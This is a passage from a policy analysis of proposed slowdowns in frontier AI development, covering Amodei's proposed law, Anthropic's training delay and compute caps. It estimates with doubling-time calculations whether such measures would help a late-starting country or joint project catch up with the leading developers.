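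- Amodei proposed a US law on 30 November that would let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up. He named no thresholds either. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller experiments continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). It is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

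The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes Congress more likely to consider new rules, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions, so a country starting late would be unwise to base its timetable on a slowdown.

### Would a slowdown help a late starter?

The measures so far would not help followers much. If the whole frontier stood still for six weeks, a follower that kept going could cut its lag by six weeks. If horizons double every 100 days, the follower's horizon would then be about a third longer relative to the leaders' than it would have been without the pause. With a doubling time of 200 days, it would be 16% longer. Anthropic's delay affects only Anthropic, whose smaller experiments will make up some of the lost time.

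A cap on computing could have a larger effect, though perhaps not a lasting one. Larsen and Dean describe a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would cut it to about a quarter of its former level. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, cutting training computation to a quarter roughly halves the horizon, which sets the leader back by one doubling. If the company's computing power then kept growing at the old rate, progress could resume at its old pace. The doubling time would stay longer only if the cap also slowed the search for better methods, or if governments kept tightening the cap.

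Whether a longer doubling time at the frontier lets followers catch up depends on how much they rely on the leaders. Suppose a follower is three doublings behind when the leaders' doubling time lengthens from 100 days to 200. If the follower keeps doubling every 100 days, it catches up in 600 days. If it slows to a doubling every 150 days because it has fewer new models to learn from, it needs 1,800 days. Both ChinaTalk and Lifland et al. expect American pacing to slow Chinese developers for this reason. A joint project that trained on the leaders' outputs would have the same problem.

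Limits on training or research slow the leaders' real progress, but longer safety testing before release does not if developers keep improving their models internally in the meantime. Followers would then have only older models to learn from, and foreign customers only older models to buy, while the leaders' own staff used the newest ones. On public charts, the frontier would seem to slow and followers would seem to catch up, but the true gap could be growing.

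Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a new project could probably grow for some time before the rules affected it, even if other countries adopted them. But he also wants strict controls on chip exports alongside the slowdown, and limits on China's use of foreign data centres. If the US wrote those controls broadly enough to cover its allies, a joint project would have fewer chips, even though the slowdown gave it more time to catch up.
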